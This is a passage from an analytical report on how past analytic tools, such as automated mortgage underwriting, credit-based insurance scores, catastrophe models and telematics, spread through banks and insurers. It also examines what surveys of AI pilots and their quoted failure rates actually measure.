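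Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found evidence that both companies had expected a higher ceiling, projecting 80 to 85% by 1999. Company representatives also gave trade journals higher figures than those in the annual reports. For Freddie Mac, the journals printed 54% for 1997, against 22% in the annual report, and more than 75% for 1999, against 50%. Some of the gap may come from swings within the year or from projections that the journals printed as results. Either way, a forecaster who relied on the companies' numbers would have overestimated both current adoption and its eventual level.

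The 60% ceiling also arose because, from the late 1990s, both companies agreed to buy loans that some large lenders had underwritten with other systems, and those loans were no longer counted. Pafenberg cites an industry survey in which about three-quarters of all 2002 mortgages went through an automated system of some kind, and more than 90% of the largest lenders had one. So the projection of 80 to 85% was far too high for the two companies' own systems but closer for automated underwriting as a whole.

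Cost was the main obstacle in the early years. An approval from Loan Prospector cost about $400 in November 1995, and lenders also paid for equipment and training. A representative of the lender InterFirst told a trade journal, "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective." Many lenders could not connect the new systems to the software they already used. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would not accept each other's approvals, so a lender that wanted to compare offers had to pay both. Most picked one, usually the company that already bought most of their loans. Early users closed loans only three to four days sooner than similar lenders.

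Use then rose sharply in 1998, during a refinancing boom in which lenders would otherwise have had to hire many more underwriters. But Pafenberg lists the boom of 2001 to 2003 among the reasons mortgage lenders were slow to move online, because handling the volume left few people to install new systems. Both accounts can be right if a boom increases the use of systems lenders already have and delays the installation of new ones.

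Automated underwriting looked more widespread when measured by lenders than by loans. In a 1996 survey by the research firm Mortech, a quarter of responding lenders had an automated underwriting system and another 27.4% were planning or budgeting for one. American Banker's *Investment in Technology Sees Slowdown As Lenders Act to Standardize* called this rate of adoption "nothing short of fantastic". But a year later, fewer than a quarter of eligible loans were going through either company's system. American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors*, apparently also from 1996, reported that 700 lenders were using Loan Prospector for a little over 1,000 mortgages a week. That averages one or two loans per lender per week, so many of these lenders must have been closer to testing the system than to using it in production.

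Automated underwriting also came later to mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), even though lenders could use the same two systems. In 2000, 29.9% of FHA loans went through an automated system, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *AU Systems Take Hold in Government Market*, and officials expected 40% the following year. The automated share of Fannie Mae's purchases had passed 30% about a year and a half earlier, and Freddie Mac's about two and a half years earlier.

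### Internet banking

Furst, Lang and Nolle (2000), in *Internet Banking*, measured adoption using a survey of examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks. In the third quarter of 1999, 20% of national banks let customers carry out transactions online. Those banks held almost 90% of the assets in the national banking system and 84% of its small deposit accounts. All of the largest banks offered the service, but only about 7% of the smallest did.

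In 1999, internet banking was near the start of its adoption curve when measured by the number of banks offering it, but it had spread almost fully when measured by share of bank assets. Internet banking customers were even more concentrated than assets. The five banks with the most had almost 36% of these customers but only 20% of small deposit accounts.

*Internet banking in the U.S*, a later article by OCC economists, reports that only about 100 banks were involved in internet banking at the end of 1997. The 1999 survey also asked about plans, and Furst and colleagues used the answers to project that 45% of national banks would offer it by the start of 2001. Almost half had no plans to do so. The projection is an inside view because it adds up each bank's own plans, so the true figure would fall below 45% if banks missed their launch dates. The survey stops at 20% adoption, so it can't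 show how long adoption took to reach 50%. The banks' call reports could supply recorded dates for that later period.

As with credit scoring, small banks had reason to delay internet banking because a website and its advertising are largely fixed costs. New banks also had reason to hesitate, since newly chartered internet banks were less profitable and less efficient than other new banks.

Many mortgage lenders that had adopted automated underwriting within a few years were slow to move their business online, which shows how much Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had mattered to the earlier adoption. Pafenberg noted that no other firm in the industry was powerful enough to impose a technology or a standard. Pafenberg also called lenders' online spending defensive, meant only to keep pace with competitors. When many internet-only lenders failed in 2000 and 2001, established lenders became less afraid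 of them and invested less. The Bass model does not account for a rival's failure delaying adoption.

### Card-fraud detection and capital models

Since the early 1990s, card issuers have used neural networks to look for fraud. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, which learns from examples how strongly each unit should influence the others. These networks learn from past card payments, some of them fraudulent, and score how suspicious each new payment looks. They are the closest of the earlier tools to present-day AI, so a record of their spread would be especially useful. But in 2001 Akhavein and colleagues found no study of it, and no standard series gives the share of issuers using them by year. Vendors publish the number of cards their software covers, but one large issuer can add millions of cards in a day, so that number is a poor measure of how quickly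 the typical bank adopted the tool.

Regulators require banks to have a minimum amount of capital, which is the money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs a bank's losses. Under Basel II, a 2004 international agreement, a bank could calculate part of that minimum using its own models of how likely borrowers were to default, but only if its supervisor approved the models.

A researcher could build an adoption curve from the dates of Basel II model approvals, but it would combine the time banks took to build the models with the time supervisors took to approve them. No standard data series separates the two delays, so the curve can't show how fast banks themselves moved. It would also level off far below 100%, because Basel II offered a simpler method with standard risk weights, and most small banks had little reason to build their own models.

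### How fast they spread

The table sets out the results, with small-business credit scoring for comparison. A dash marks a figure that the records above do not supply.

| Tool | Who or what was counted | First commercial use | Recorded share | 10% to 50% | 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-business credit scoring | 95 large banking organizations | 1992 | 58% (June 1997) | 2.0 years | 4.8 years, partly extrapolated |
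| Desktop Underwriter | Loans Fannie Mae bought | 1995 | 60% (2002) | 2.6 years | Not reached |
| Loan Prospector | Loans Freddie Mac bought | 1995 | 60% (2002) | 2 to 4.5 years | Not reached |
| Any automated underwriting system | Largest mortgage lenders | 1980s to 1995 | Over 90% (2002) | — | — |
| Automated underwriting of FHA loans | FHA loans | — | 29.9% (2000) | — | — |
| Internet banking | National banks | Mid-1990s | 20% (late 1999) | — | — |
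| Cash machines | US banks | Late 1960s | — | — | — |
| Consumer credit scores | Consumer lenders | 1970s or 1989 | — | — | — |
| Neural-network fraud detection | Card issuers | Early 1990s | — | — | — |
| Capital models under Basel II | Banks | After 2004 | — | — | — |

Only three rows have a speed, and two of those describe nearly the same event. In all three, the share reached half about four to five years after the tool came into use. A base rate for AI in banking drawn from these rows would probably be too fast, because tools that failed leave no adoption curve. By the mid-1990s, for example, mortgage lenders had largely given up on systems that imitated human underwriters, and nobody plotted their rise and fall. In an invented example, banks tried ten tools in the 1990s, of which four reached half of all banks within five years and six faded away. A researcher looking for adoption curves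 today would find only the four and conclude that tools take less than five years to reach half the industry, although the true chance that a new tool would do so was 40%. The best protection is to choose the tools from documents written before anyone knew the outcome. The Mortech survey is one such document. It recorded the rise of automated underwriting and, in the same year, found fewer lenders investing in software for marketing decisions.

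The samples also lean towards large banks. The small-business survey covered only large banking organizations, and the 90% for automated underwriting describes the largest lenders, so the spread across all banks was almost certainly slower. The choice of starting date can matter even more. Automated underwriting took four to five years to handle half of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's purchases if measured from the 1995 launches, six or seven from Countrywide's 1993 system, and more than ten from the first work at PMI in the 1980s. To apply these speeds to AI, a forecaster would have to decide which of those dates corresponds to the release of ChatGPT in 2022, which can't be determined from the records.

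## How earlier analytics spread through insurance

As in banking, the share of insurers that use a tool and the share of policies or premiums it affects can rise at different speeds and level off at different percentages.

### Credit-based insurance scores

A credit-based insurance score uses a person's credit history to predict how much their claims will cost. It draws on much the same information as a lender's credit score, such as late payments and the age of accounts, but analysts fit it to past insurance losses instead of past loan defaults. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *FACTA Report Credit Based Insurance Scores* (2007), Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, released the first modern version for home insurance in 1993 and one for car insurance in 1995. ChoicePoint, a data company, released a competing car insurance score at about the same time.

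The scores predicted claims well. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) analyzed car policies from 2000 and 2001 and compared the tenth of customers with the lowest scores to the tenth with the highest. Insurers paid 1.7 times as much for damage the low scorers did to other people's property, even after the FTC adjusted for age, driving history and other standard factors.

Competition also pushed insurers to adopt scores. In the early 1990s the car insurer Progressive used better risk prediction to find drivers whom its rivals were overcharging, offered them lower prices and won some of them over. Many rivals responded by developing and using scores. An insurer without them risked losing its safest customers and keeping the costly ones, so insurers had a stronger reason to copy their rivals than they would with most tools.

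The best evidence on timing is a survey of the 100 largest car insurers by Conning, an investment and research firm. In Conning's *Insurance Scoring In Personal Automobile Insurance* (2001), 92% of the insurers that replied used scoring models. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *The Use of Credit History for Personal Lines of Insurance* (2002), more than half of these users had started in 1998 or later. So fewer than 46% of respondents were users at the end of 1997, and the share at least doubled within four years. However, the Academy describes the 92% as insurers that use credit data, a looser definition that would include an insurer that only checks for bankruptcies.

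These two points give an upper limit on how long the rise took. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, ln(y / (1 − y)) was below −0.16 at the end of 1997 and 2.44 at the time of Conning's survey. Even if the survey took place as late as December 2001, the speed b was at least 0.65, so the share took at most 6.8 years to go from 10% to 90% and at most 3.4 years to go from 10% to 50%. An earlier survey date or a lower ceiling would imply a faster rise.

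Illinois's insurance regulator sent a survey to all the state's car and home insurers in April 2001. Insurance Journal (2002) reported the results, which give market shares as well as the number of companies.

| Use of credit information in Illinois | Car insurers | Share of car market | Home insurers | Share of home market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used it, or planned to within 12 months | 205 | 68% | 172 | 79% |
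| Used it to set prices | 164 | 61% | 102 | 29% |
| Charged more for the worst credit | 112 | 54% | 65 | 19% |
| Periodically rechecked existing customers | 67 | 14% | 54 | 15% |

Counting the firms that had adopted internet banking understated its spread, but the same method may have overstated the spread of insurance scores. More than 90% of the large insurers in Conning's survey used credit data, but the insurers that used it or planned to held only 68% of the Illinois car insurance market. The gap could be due to a single insurer that had many Illinois customers and no plans to use credit data.

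The last row of the table shows how far the effect on policies lagged behind adoption. Many insurers scored people only when they applied. In Conning's survey, 38% of insurers did not use credit history at renewal, and the FTC found that some avoided doing so because it might damage relations with existing customers. If an insurer scores only new customers and replaces 15% of its customers each year, it counts as an adopter from the first day but has scored only 56% of its policyholders after five years.

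Most insurers could move quickly because they bought their scores. Fair Isaac had roughly 350 insurers as customers in 2005, and one of its representatives counted only six insurers with their own scoring model in 2006. Those few were large, and industry participants told the FTC that in-house scores accounted for about half of the market among insurers that used scores. By then the fifteen largest car insurers, which had 72% of the market in 2005, all used scores.

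### The ceiling that state law set

Most state restrictions came after the scores had spread. By February 2002, according to Insurance Journal, 21 states had bills to ban or restrict the scores. That year the National Conference of Insurance Legislators released a model law for states to copy. It barred insurers from refusing a customer or raising a price based on credit information alone. It also required them to tell applicants that they used credit information, explain decisions that went against a customer, and file their scoring models with the state. By June 2006, 48 states had acted in some way, and 27 of them had adopted the model law or something close to it. These rules changed how insurers used the scores but stopped few insurers from using them.

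Only a few states went further. In car insurance, the FTC counted three bans in force in 2006. Hawaii banned scores by statute, and California and Massachusetts did so through their control of insurers' prices. New Jersey also had an effective ban until a 2004 bulletin allowed scores under conditions. Maryland bars any use of credit history in home insurance and allows it in car insurance only for pricing a new policy, according to NAIC's *Use of Credit Reports/Scoring in Underwriting* (2025), a chart of state rules.

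A ban in a few states hardly changes the count of adopters, because a national insurer that uses scores in 47 states still counts as one adopter. The ban does limit the share of policies that are scored. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts had 14% of the US population in the 2020 census, so if car policies are distributed like the population, insurers can use scores for at most about 86% of them. FICO (formerly Fair Isaac), which sells the scores, estimates that 95% of car insurers and 85% of home insurers use them in states that allow it.

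The ceiling also depends on what counts as a ban, and 86% is the better figure for car insurance. NAIC (2024) lists eight states that ban the scores in pricing or in offering and renewing policies, adding Maryland, Michigan, Nevada, Oregon and Utah to the three above. Those eight have 23% of the population, which would lower the ceiling to 77%, but the NAIC's chart shows that Oregon and Utah let insurers use credit history alongside other factors.

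Michigan's ban on using credit scores to set car insurance prices has had little effect on pricing. The governor tried to prohibit credit-based scores, but in 2010 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the insurance regulator lacked the authority to do so. Insurance Journal reported that laws in force since March 2013 stop insurers from using credit information to deny, cancel or refuse to renew a policy. In 2019 legislators also barred insurers from using a "credit score" to set car insurance prices. The Michigan Legislature's *Insurance Code of 1956*, as amended, defines a credit score as the number from 300 to 850 that a consumer reporting agency assigns, and defines an insurance score separately. Insurers therefore kept using insurance scores, according to Bankrate's *Michigan’s car insurance reform bill promised fairer premiums. Why didn’t it succeed?* (2025).

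Washington's insurance commissioner issued an emergency ban on credit scoring in March 2021, and a judge refused to halt it that April (Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner, 2021). The commissioner adopted a second rule in February 2022, but another judge overturned it in July, finding that he had exceeded his authority because a state law specifically allowed the scores (La Corte, 2022). While the court had the rule on hold, some insurers went back to scoring and others did not (Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner, 2022), so lifting a ban may not immediately restore the old level of use. The NAIC's chart still listed the temporary ban in June 2025, nearly three years after the ruling, which is a reason to check such lists against court decisions.

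Some states also require insurers to publish their scoring models. Most insurers told the FTC that they used different models in those states to keep competitors from copying the ones they used elsewhere. Such a rule can change a tool's quality without changing its adoption curve.

### Linear models in car and home pricing

A generalized linear model estimates how much each characteristic of a customer, such as age, address or type of car, raises or lowers expected claims when the others stay the same. An insurer can then set a price by multiplying a base rate by one factor for each characteristic.

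Unlike simpler methods, the model separates overlapping risks. If young drivers tend to own older cars, an insurer that uses simple averages to set one surcharge for youth and another for old cars may charge a young driver with an old car twice for the same risk.

John Nelder and Robert Wedderburn introduced generalized linear models in 1972, but according to the FTC, actuaries at American insurers began using them only in the 1990s. In the same years, insurers were combining company-wide data into single databases, which made models much easier to build. The linear models made it easier for insurers to develop their own credit-based scores, and may have made them more willing to buy scores from others. The Bass model's assumption that each tool spreads independently is therefore wrong here, and treating linear models and insurance scores as separate cases would count one wave of adoption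 twice.

The FTC does not report what share of insurers used linear models in any year, and the regulators' 2021 car insurance survey left these models out. A count of firms using linear models would also be a poor guide to how many policies were priced with them, because an actuary can use such a model to check prices that the company sets in another way.

### Catastrophe models and Hurricane Andrew

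A catastrophe model simulates thousands of possible storms or earthquakes and estimates the damage each would do to the buildings an insurer covers, to show how much the insurer could lose. Karen Clark founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR), which introduced its first hurricane model in 1987. In 1992 the company had about 30 clients, Clark said in Claims Journal's *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (2017).

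Insurers were then using much cruder methods. They typically managed risk by the amount of premium they collected, and they sent reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, no data on the buildings they covered. Reinsurers worked from the total insured value in each state and had little idea where the properties were, according to Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022). Many in the industry had come to believe that a hurricane could cost insurers $7 billion at most, Clark told Insurance & Technology.

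Hurricane Andrew struck south Florida on August 24, 1992. Four hours later AIR sent its clients a fax estimating that losses could exceed $13 billion, and nobody believed it, Clark recalled in Intelligent Insurer's *Karen Clark interview the vital development of cat risk models*. Reactions ranged from "skepticism to outrage", an AIR executive told Business Insurance (2012). Churney and Ma, writing for AIR, explain that companies that judged risk by their own past experience could not imagine such a loss. Losses reached $15.5 billion, a total that took about nine months to sink in, and eleven insurers became insolvent.

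Pressure from other companies made it hard for insurers to treat Hurricane Andrew as a freak event and carry on as before. In *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, Clark (1992) was disturbed that so many people were acting as if the storm had been rare. Reinsurers had seen how much they could lose, and many began using catastrophe models to decide what to cover. Primary insurers, which sell policies to the public, followed later. From the mid-1990s they used models, usually with help from their brokers, to produce the data they needed to buy reinsurance, according to Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Modelling cat risk* (2017). Rating agencies, which grade insurers' ability to pay claims, also began asking for model results. Even insurers that distrusted the models now had a reason to run them, much as mortgage lenders had a reason to use credit scores once Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac scored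 the loans they bought.

Clark told Claims Journal that the models had the same basic structure before Andrew and 25 years after it. Catastrophe models are therefore the clearest case in either industry of adoption speeding up because demand changed rather than the technology. A forecaster who fitted a curve to AIR's client list in July 1992 could not have foreseen the change, because nothing in the earlier data pointed to it.

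In its own slides, the modeler, by then called AIR Worldwide (2012), reported that reinsurers used its models to price more than 90% of US reinsurance capacity and that 20 of the 25 largest home insurers in Florida relied on them. The first figure is a share of the cover that reinsurers offer, and the second is a share of companies. Both leave out anyone who used only a competitor's model, so they are minimums for catastrophe models as a whole if AIR's numbers are right. They date from 20 years after Andrew and don't show when the shares passed 50%. Milliman's *What is a catastrophe model?* places adoption between Andrew in 1992 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

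### Telematics

Telematics in car insurance, also called usage-based insurance, bases prices on recorded driving, such as distance, speed and hard braking. Progressive first tried it in Texas in the late 1990s. PTOLEMUS's *UBI NORAM Study 2025 leaflet* (2025) credits the company with the first plug-in recording device for personal cars, the first advertising campaign and the first surcharges for risky driving. The other three of the four largest insurers, State Farm, Allstate and GEICO, have also adopted it.

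The figures for telematics differ widely depending on what they count.

| What is counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Four largest US car insurers that use telematics | 100% |
| Policyholders who view telematics apps positively | 82% |
| US consumers who know of telematics | 78% |
| Respondents open to switching to usage-based insurance | 60% |
| US consumers who have enrolled | 26% |

The awareness and enrollment figures are from EMARKETER's *Telematics Insurance 2026* (2026). The data on attitudes are from a survey by the IoT Insurance Observatory and Arity, which Insurance Journal reported in January 2026. Arity analyzes driving data, so it has an interest in the result. A third of the people who know of telematics have enrolled (26% / 78%). Some of them may have since left, so the share of drivers whose current price depends on their driving could be lower than 26%.

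The share of premiums is lower still. If the 26% all have current policies and get an average discount of 10%, an invented figure, telematics policies bring in 24% of all premiums. The discounts reduce the total that drivers pay by only 2.6%. One tool can therefore have an adoption figure of 100%, 26%, 24% or 2.6%, depending on the measure.

A forecast in dollars also needs to be compared with the size of the market. Insurtech Insights' *The Evolution of Telematics Programs*, from about 2020, forecast that telematics policies would account for $22 billion to $32 billion of the personal car insurance market by 2025. Americans were then paying roughly $250 billion a year for that insurance, so the forecast amounted to 9 to 13% of premiums, and a smaller share once prices rose. PTOLEMUS (2025) counted over 60 million usage-based customers in September 2025, but calculating their share requires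 a count of all insured drivers.

Progressive's share of the US car insurance market doubled between 2013 and 2024, according to PTOLEMUS. That share includes customers who never let the company record their driving, so it doesn't measure how many of its policies telematics affects. It is also weak evidence that telematics caused the growth, since Progressive had long priced risk better than its competitors.

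Progressive pioneered telematics, and its pricing had also pushed rivals towards credit-based scores. Both tools sort drivers by risk. Yet over 90% of large insurers in Conning's survey were using credit data within about six years of the first car score, while only about a quarter of consumers have enrolled in telematics more than 25 years after the first trials. Consent probably explains most of the difference. An insurer can order a score on every applicant, but drivers have to agree to be recorded, and those who expect a poor result have little reason to agree.

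### Life insurance without a medical examination

Traditionally, someone applying for a large life insurance policy gave blood and urine samples and saw an examiner. In accelerated underwriting, the insurer replaces these with data it can obtain quickly, such as prescription histories and driving records, and often uses a model to identify applicants who can safely skip the examination. American life insurers began introducing such programs in the 2010s. Many widened them in 2020, when the pandemic kept examiners out of people's homes.

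To estimate how widely insurers use accelerated underwriting, a forecaster needs the share of insurers with a program, the share of their applicants who fall within its age and coverage limits, and the share of those eligible applicants whom the insurer lets skip the medical examination. If, hypothetically, 90% of insurers had a program, 60% of their applicants were eligible and half of those skipped the examination, accelerated underwriting would cover 27% of applications, assuming insurers of equal size. An adoption curve would need dated figures for all three shares.

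### How fast they spread, and whether insurers were slower

The table follows the one for banking, with separate rows for firms and for business affected.

| Tool | Who or what was counted | First commercial use | Recorded share | 10% to 50% | 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car insurance scores | Large car insurers that replied to Conning | 1995 | 92% (2001) | At most 3.4 years, estimated | At most 6.8 years, estimated |
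| Credit information in car insurance | Illinois market share of users and planned users | Before 1993 | 68% (2001) | — | — |
| Credit information in home insurance | Illinois market share of users and planned users | Before 1993 | 79% (2001) | — | — |
| Linear pricing models | US car and home insurers | 1990s | — | — | — |
| Catastrophe models | 25 largest Florida home insurers, AIR's models only | 1987 | 80% (2012) | — | — |
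| Catastrophe models | US reinsurance capacity, AIR's models only | 1987 | Over 90% (2012) | — | — |
| Telematics | Four largest US car insurers | Late 1990s (trials) | 100% (2025) | — | — |
| Telematics | US consumers enrolled | Late 1990s (trials) | 26% (2026) | — | — |
| Accelerated underwriting | US life insurers | 2010s | — | — | — |

Judging by the records, insurers could have been somewhat slower than banks, equally fast or faster. Scores based on consumer credit history reached small-business lending, mortgages, and home and car insurance at nearly the same time, between 1992 and 1995. The limits for car insurance scores, 3.4 and 6.8 years, overlap with those for small-business scoring at large banks, 2.0 and 4.8 years.

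This comparison rests on one insurance tool and on surveys of large firms in both industries, so it could miss a difference of a year or two. A second comparison, using Conning's survey, looks better for insurers. In 2001, 92% of Conning's respondents used insurance scores, while lenders relied mainly on a credit score in nearly 80% of mortgage decisions, by an online broker's estimate. But the first figure is a share of companies and the second is a share of decisions, and many of those insurers scored only some of their customers.

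Like catastrophe models, automated mortgage underwriting in banking started slowly, with few users until Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released their systems. In choosing a reference class for an AI tool, whether a customer must agree to its use and whether a powerful trading partner demands it probably matter more than whether the adopter is a bank or an insurer.

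## How long pilots take to reach production

Records of earlier tools mostly show when firms put them to use, and seldom how long firms had tested them first. Surveys of AI cover many pilots but give few dates for their outcomes. Forecasting production use from pilots requires both the share of pilots that reach production (the success rate) and the time they take to get there. A long wait delays adoption, and a low success rate can lower the level at which adoption peaks, unless firms that fail try again.

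### Why one survey gives neither figure

Suppose an industry always has 100 pilots running (the numbers here are invented). Each year 20 reach production, firms abandon another 20, and they start 40 new ones.

average stay = pilots running / pilots ending per year = 100 / 40 = 2.5 years

success rate = pilots reaching production / pilots ending = 20 / 40 = 50%

The first formula is Little's law, from the study of queues. It holds even if some pilots last much longer than others, as long as the number of pilots is steady. The result is an average over all pilots, including the failures, so if firms gave up on the failures after one year, the successes must have taken four years on average.

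Both formulas need the number of pilots that end each year. Most surveys instead record what stage each project has reached. In this example, the share of projects at each stage changes every year even though nothing about the pilots changes. If firms keep every system they launch, 20 systems are in production after one year, and pilots make up 83% of live projects (pilots plus systems in production). After five years, 100 systems are in production, and pilots make up 50%.

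Rapid growth in new pilots pushes that share up again. In the table below, year 0 is the fifth year of the steady example, and from then on firms double the number of new pilots every year. As before, 40% of the pilots running at the start of each year end during it, and half of those reach production.

| Year | New pilots | Pilots ending | Reaching production | Still running at year end | In production at year end | Share of live projects in pilot |
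|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 140 | 120 | 54% |
| 2 | 160 | 56 | 28 | 244 | 148 | 62% |
| 3 | 320 | 98 | 49 | 466 | 197 | 70% |

Without the growth, the share in pilot would have fallen to 38% by year 3. Dividing that year's launches by its new pilots gives a success rate of 15%, and dividing the pilots still running by the number that ended that year gives an average time in pilot of 4.8 years. Both results are wrong because 320 of the 466 running pilots are less than a year old.

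Timing only the finished pilots underestimates how long pilots take to reach production. Suppose half of all successful pilots take six months and the other half take three years, for an average of 21 months. Two years after the tool comes out, every pilot that has reached production will have taken six months, so a survey of launched systems would put the typical wait at six months.

A forecaster can avoid these errors by following all the pilots that began in the same period. In the example, a running pilot has a 20% chance each year of reaching production and a 20% chance of being dropped, so:

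share in production after n years = 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^n)

The share of pilots that have launched is then 20% after one year, 32% after two, 39% after three and 46% after five. Pilots still running are censored, like the banks that had not yet adopted small-business scoring. Abandoned pilots need separate treatment because they will never launch. Treating them as censored too would give a launched share of 1 − 0.8^n after n years, which reaches 67% at five years and approaches 100%.

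### The EIOPA survey of European insurers

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU's insurance supervisor, opened a two-month survey on generative AI to all insurers in May 2025 (EIOPA, 2025). EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) covers 347 insurers in 25 countries, which write an estimated 80% of EU premiums according to the consultancy iason. The sample therefore represents the market well by premium, but probably represents small insurers less well.

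Of these insurers, 65% used generative AI and another 23% planned to within three years, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). If every plan succeeds, use will reach 88% by mid-2028. This forecast is an inside view based on the firms' own plans, like the examiners' projection for internet banking.

EIOPA (2026) described the 65% as actively using generative AI but added that most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. An insurer with only a pilot could count as a user, so 65% is an upper limit on the share with a generative AI system in production.

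The insurers listed 957 uses in total. The counts marked "about" in the table are EIOPA's percentages applied to that total. The figure for customer-facing uses past the pilot stage comes from Lehtmets (2026), who reports in *EIOPA's Third IDD Report* that 75% of customer-facing applications were still at proof of concept.

| Type of use | Number | Share of all uses |
|---|---|---|
| Internal work, such as data extraction, drafting and coding | about 612 | 64% |
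| Customer-facing, such as chatbots and voicebots | about 345 | 36% |
| Customer-facing and past proof of concept | about 86 | 9% |
| Agentic and customer-facing | 49 | 5% |
| Agentic and back-office | 35 | 4% |

If the insurers listed all their projects, at most 86 of the 347 insurers, or 25%, had a customer-facing system past the pilot stage. The share was lower if some insurers had more than one such system.

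Systems that support a person's judgment were common. Agentic systems, which carry out a task with little human direction, made up 9% of uses (14% of customer-facing uses and 6% of internal ones), and most were in early development. Systems already in production included chatbots that give information about claims and software that summarizes customer calls. The lawyers Mitton and Smith (2026), in *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, interpret the results as showing limited appetite for agents, especially in dealings with customers. A successful agent pilot may therefore enter production with a person still approving each step, and forecasters should record that separately from automation.

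The 75% figure looks like evidence that pilots stall, but it fits almost any success rate. ChatGPT came out about two and a half years before the survey, so few of the pilots can have been older than that. Suppose insurers started customer-facing pilots at a constant pace over those 2.5 years, each running pilot always had the same chance of ending, and insurers listed only live projects. Then:

r = (1 − e^(−2.5/m)) / (2.5/m)

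share of live projects in pilot = r / (r + s × (1 − r))

m is the average stay in years, s is the success rate, and r is the share of all pilots ever started that are still running. The values in each row below produce the same survey result.

| Success rate | Average stay | Share of live projects in pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 year | 75% |
| 50% | 2.2 years | 75% |
| 90% | 3.7 years | 75% |

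If insurers started more pilots each year, as seems likely, the pilot lengths that fit the data would be shorter in every row. Asking the same insurers two years later what had happened to each of the 957 uses would help show which row is most accurate, because the number of abandoned projects would differ greatly from row to row.

More recent surveys of insurers have the same weakness. In July 2026, the consulting firm Capgemini found that most property and casualty insurers were still at the pilot stage (Rodriguez, 2026, *Most P&C insurers remain stuck in the AI pilot stage*). "Stuck" may be the wrong word, because insurers may have launched or dropped the pilots they had a year earlier and begun others. In October, research by the consulting firm Accenture found that one in four insurers were scaling AI (Hughes, 2026, *One in four insurers are scaling AI to reinvent their business*). Scaling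 comes after a first launch, so many of the other three-quarters may also have something in production.

### What the quoted failure rates measure

The most widely quoted failure rate for AI pilots, 95%, comes from a 2025 report by NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project that designs protocols for AI agents to work together. Fortune (2025) reported that about 5% of pilot programs had achieved rapid revenue growth and that most of the rest had little or no measurable effect on profit. Another common failure rate, 42%, comes from S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025). The research firm Gartner reported in May 2024 that 48% of AI projects reach production.

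| Source | What was counted | What counted as failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NANDA, as reported by Fortune | Pilot programs | No rapid revenue growth | About 95% |
| S&P Global | Companies | Dropping most AI projects before production | 42% |
| S&P Global | Pilots, averaged by company | Abandoned before production | 46% |
| S&P Global | Organizations that had invested in generative AI | No strong positive effect on any of seven objectives | 46% |
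| Gartner | AI projects | Never reaching production | 52% |

If a pilot went into production and saved a claims department an hour a day, Gartner would count it as a success, but NANDA would probably count it as a failure.

Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, could find no calculation behind the study's 95% figure. Kevin Werbach, a Wharton business school professor quoted in the article, could not work out where it came from either. The closest number Werbach found was a 5% rate of successful implementation for custom AI tools, which is a much narrower claim. Success meant a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit, so the other 95% may still have returned something. It is also unclear which companies the 5% is a share of. In the relevant chart, 20% of companies had piloted such a tool and 5% had implemented one successfully. The success rate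 among firms that ran a pilot is one in four if both percentages are shares of all companies, but one in twenty if the 5% covers only firms that ran a pilot.

Accounts of the sample also differ. Fortune reported 150 interviews, a survey of 350 employees and 300 public deployments, whereas Raynovich counted 52 interviews and found little about who took part. According to a second Fortune article (2025), NANDA might gain from the idea that current methods fail, since it is developing an alternative, but there was no sign that it had skewed the results. Because the denominator is unclear and the definition of success is strict, the 95% figure can't serve as a base rate for reaching production. Raynovich's counter-evidence can't either. His firm, Futuriom, has collected more than 130 published company case studies that cite gains from AI, but he acknowledges that the collection favors successes.

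S&P Global's question was much closer to what a forecaster needs. The company asked people at organizations with AI in production or in trials what percentage of AI pilots their organization had abandoned before production, to the best of their knowledge. The survey's 1,006 respondents were mid-level and senior IT and business staff from all industries in North America and Europe. They answered in October and November 2024, so the 42% often quoted for 2025 describes 2024.

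Three features of the survey limit its use as a base rate:

- The 46% is an average over companies, with no weight for how many pilots each one ran. If one company drops both of its two pilots and another drops 20 out of 100, the average is 60%, although together they dropped only 22% of their pilots.
- The question had no time limit. Some respondents may have counted only pilots already dropped, and others may have guessed how the running ones would end. On the first reading, the remaining 54% includes pilots that will fail later.
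- Respondents reported on their whole organization from memory, and people at different levels see different things. A 2026 BlackRock survey of 463 insurance executives found a 22-point gap between top executives and the level below in how far they thought AI had come, according to Insurance Business' *Insurance C-suites see far more AI progress than senior managers do* (2026). A forecaster who compared chief executives' answers in one year with managers' answers in the next could see a large decline that never happened.

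The share of companies that dropped most of their projects rose from 17% to 42% in a year. S&P Global attributes the rise to pressure to deliver quickly. Adoption sped up at the same time, with the share of companies using generative AI in production rising from 41% to 60%, compared with the 47% that companies had forecast for late 2024. A rising abandonment rate is therefore a poor sign that adoption is slowing. For example, a firm that starts 10 pilots and launches six abandons 40%, while a firm that starts 30 and launches 12 abandons 60% but has twice as many systems in use. Progress may have been harder to sustain after that. In January 2026, *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026) discussed the next round of the survey and described a clogged pipeline, with many projects in limited deployment and overall maturity stalling while use grew.

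S&P Global and Gartner both put the success rate of AI pilots at about half. They asked about AI in all industries and did not track individual pilots, so their agreement is only weak support for that figure. Half is still a reasonable starting point for banks and insurers until better data arrive, with a wide range of perhaps 25% to 75%.

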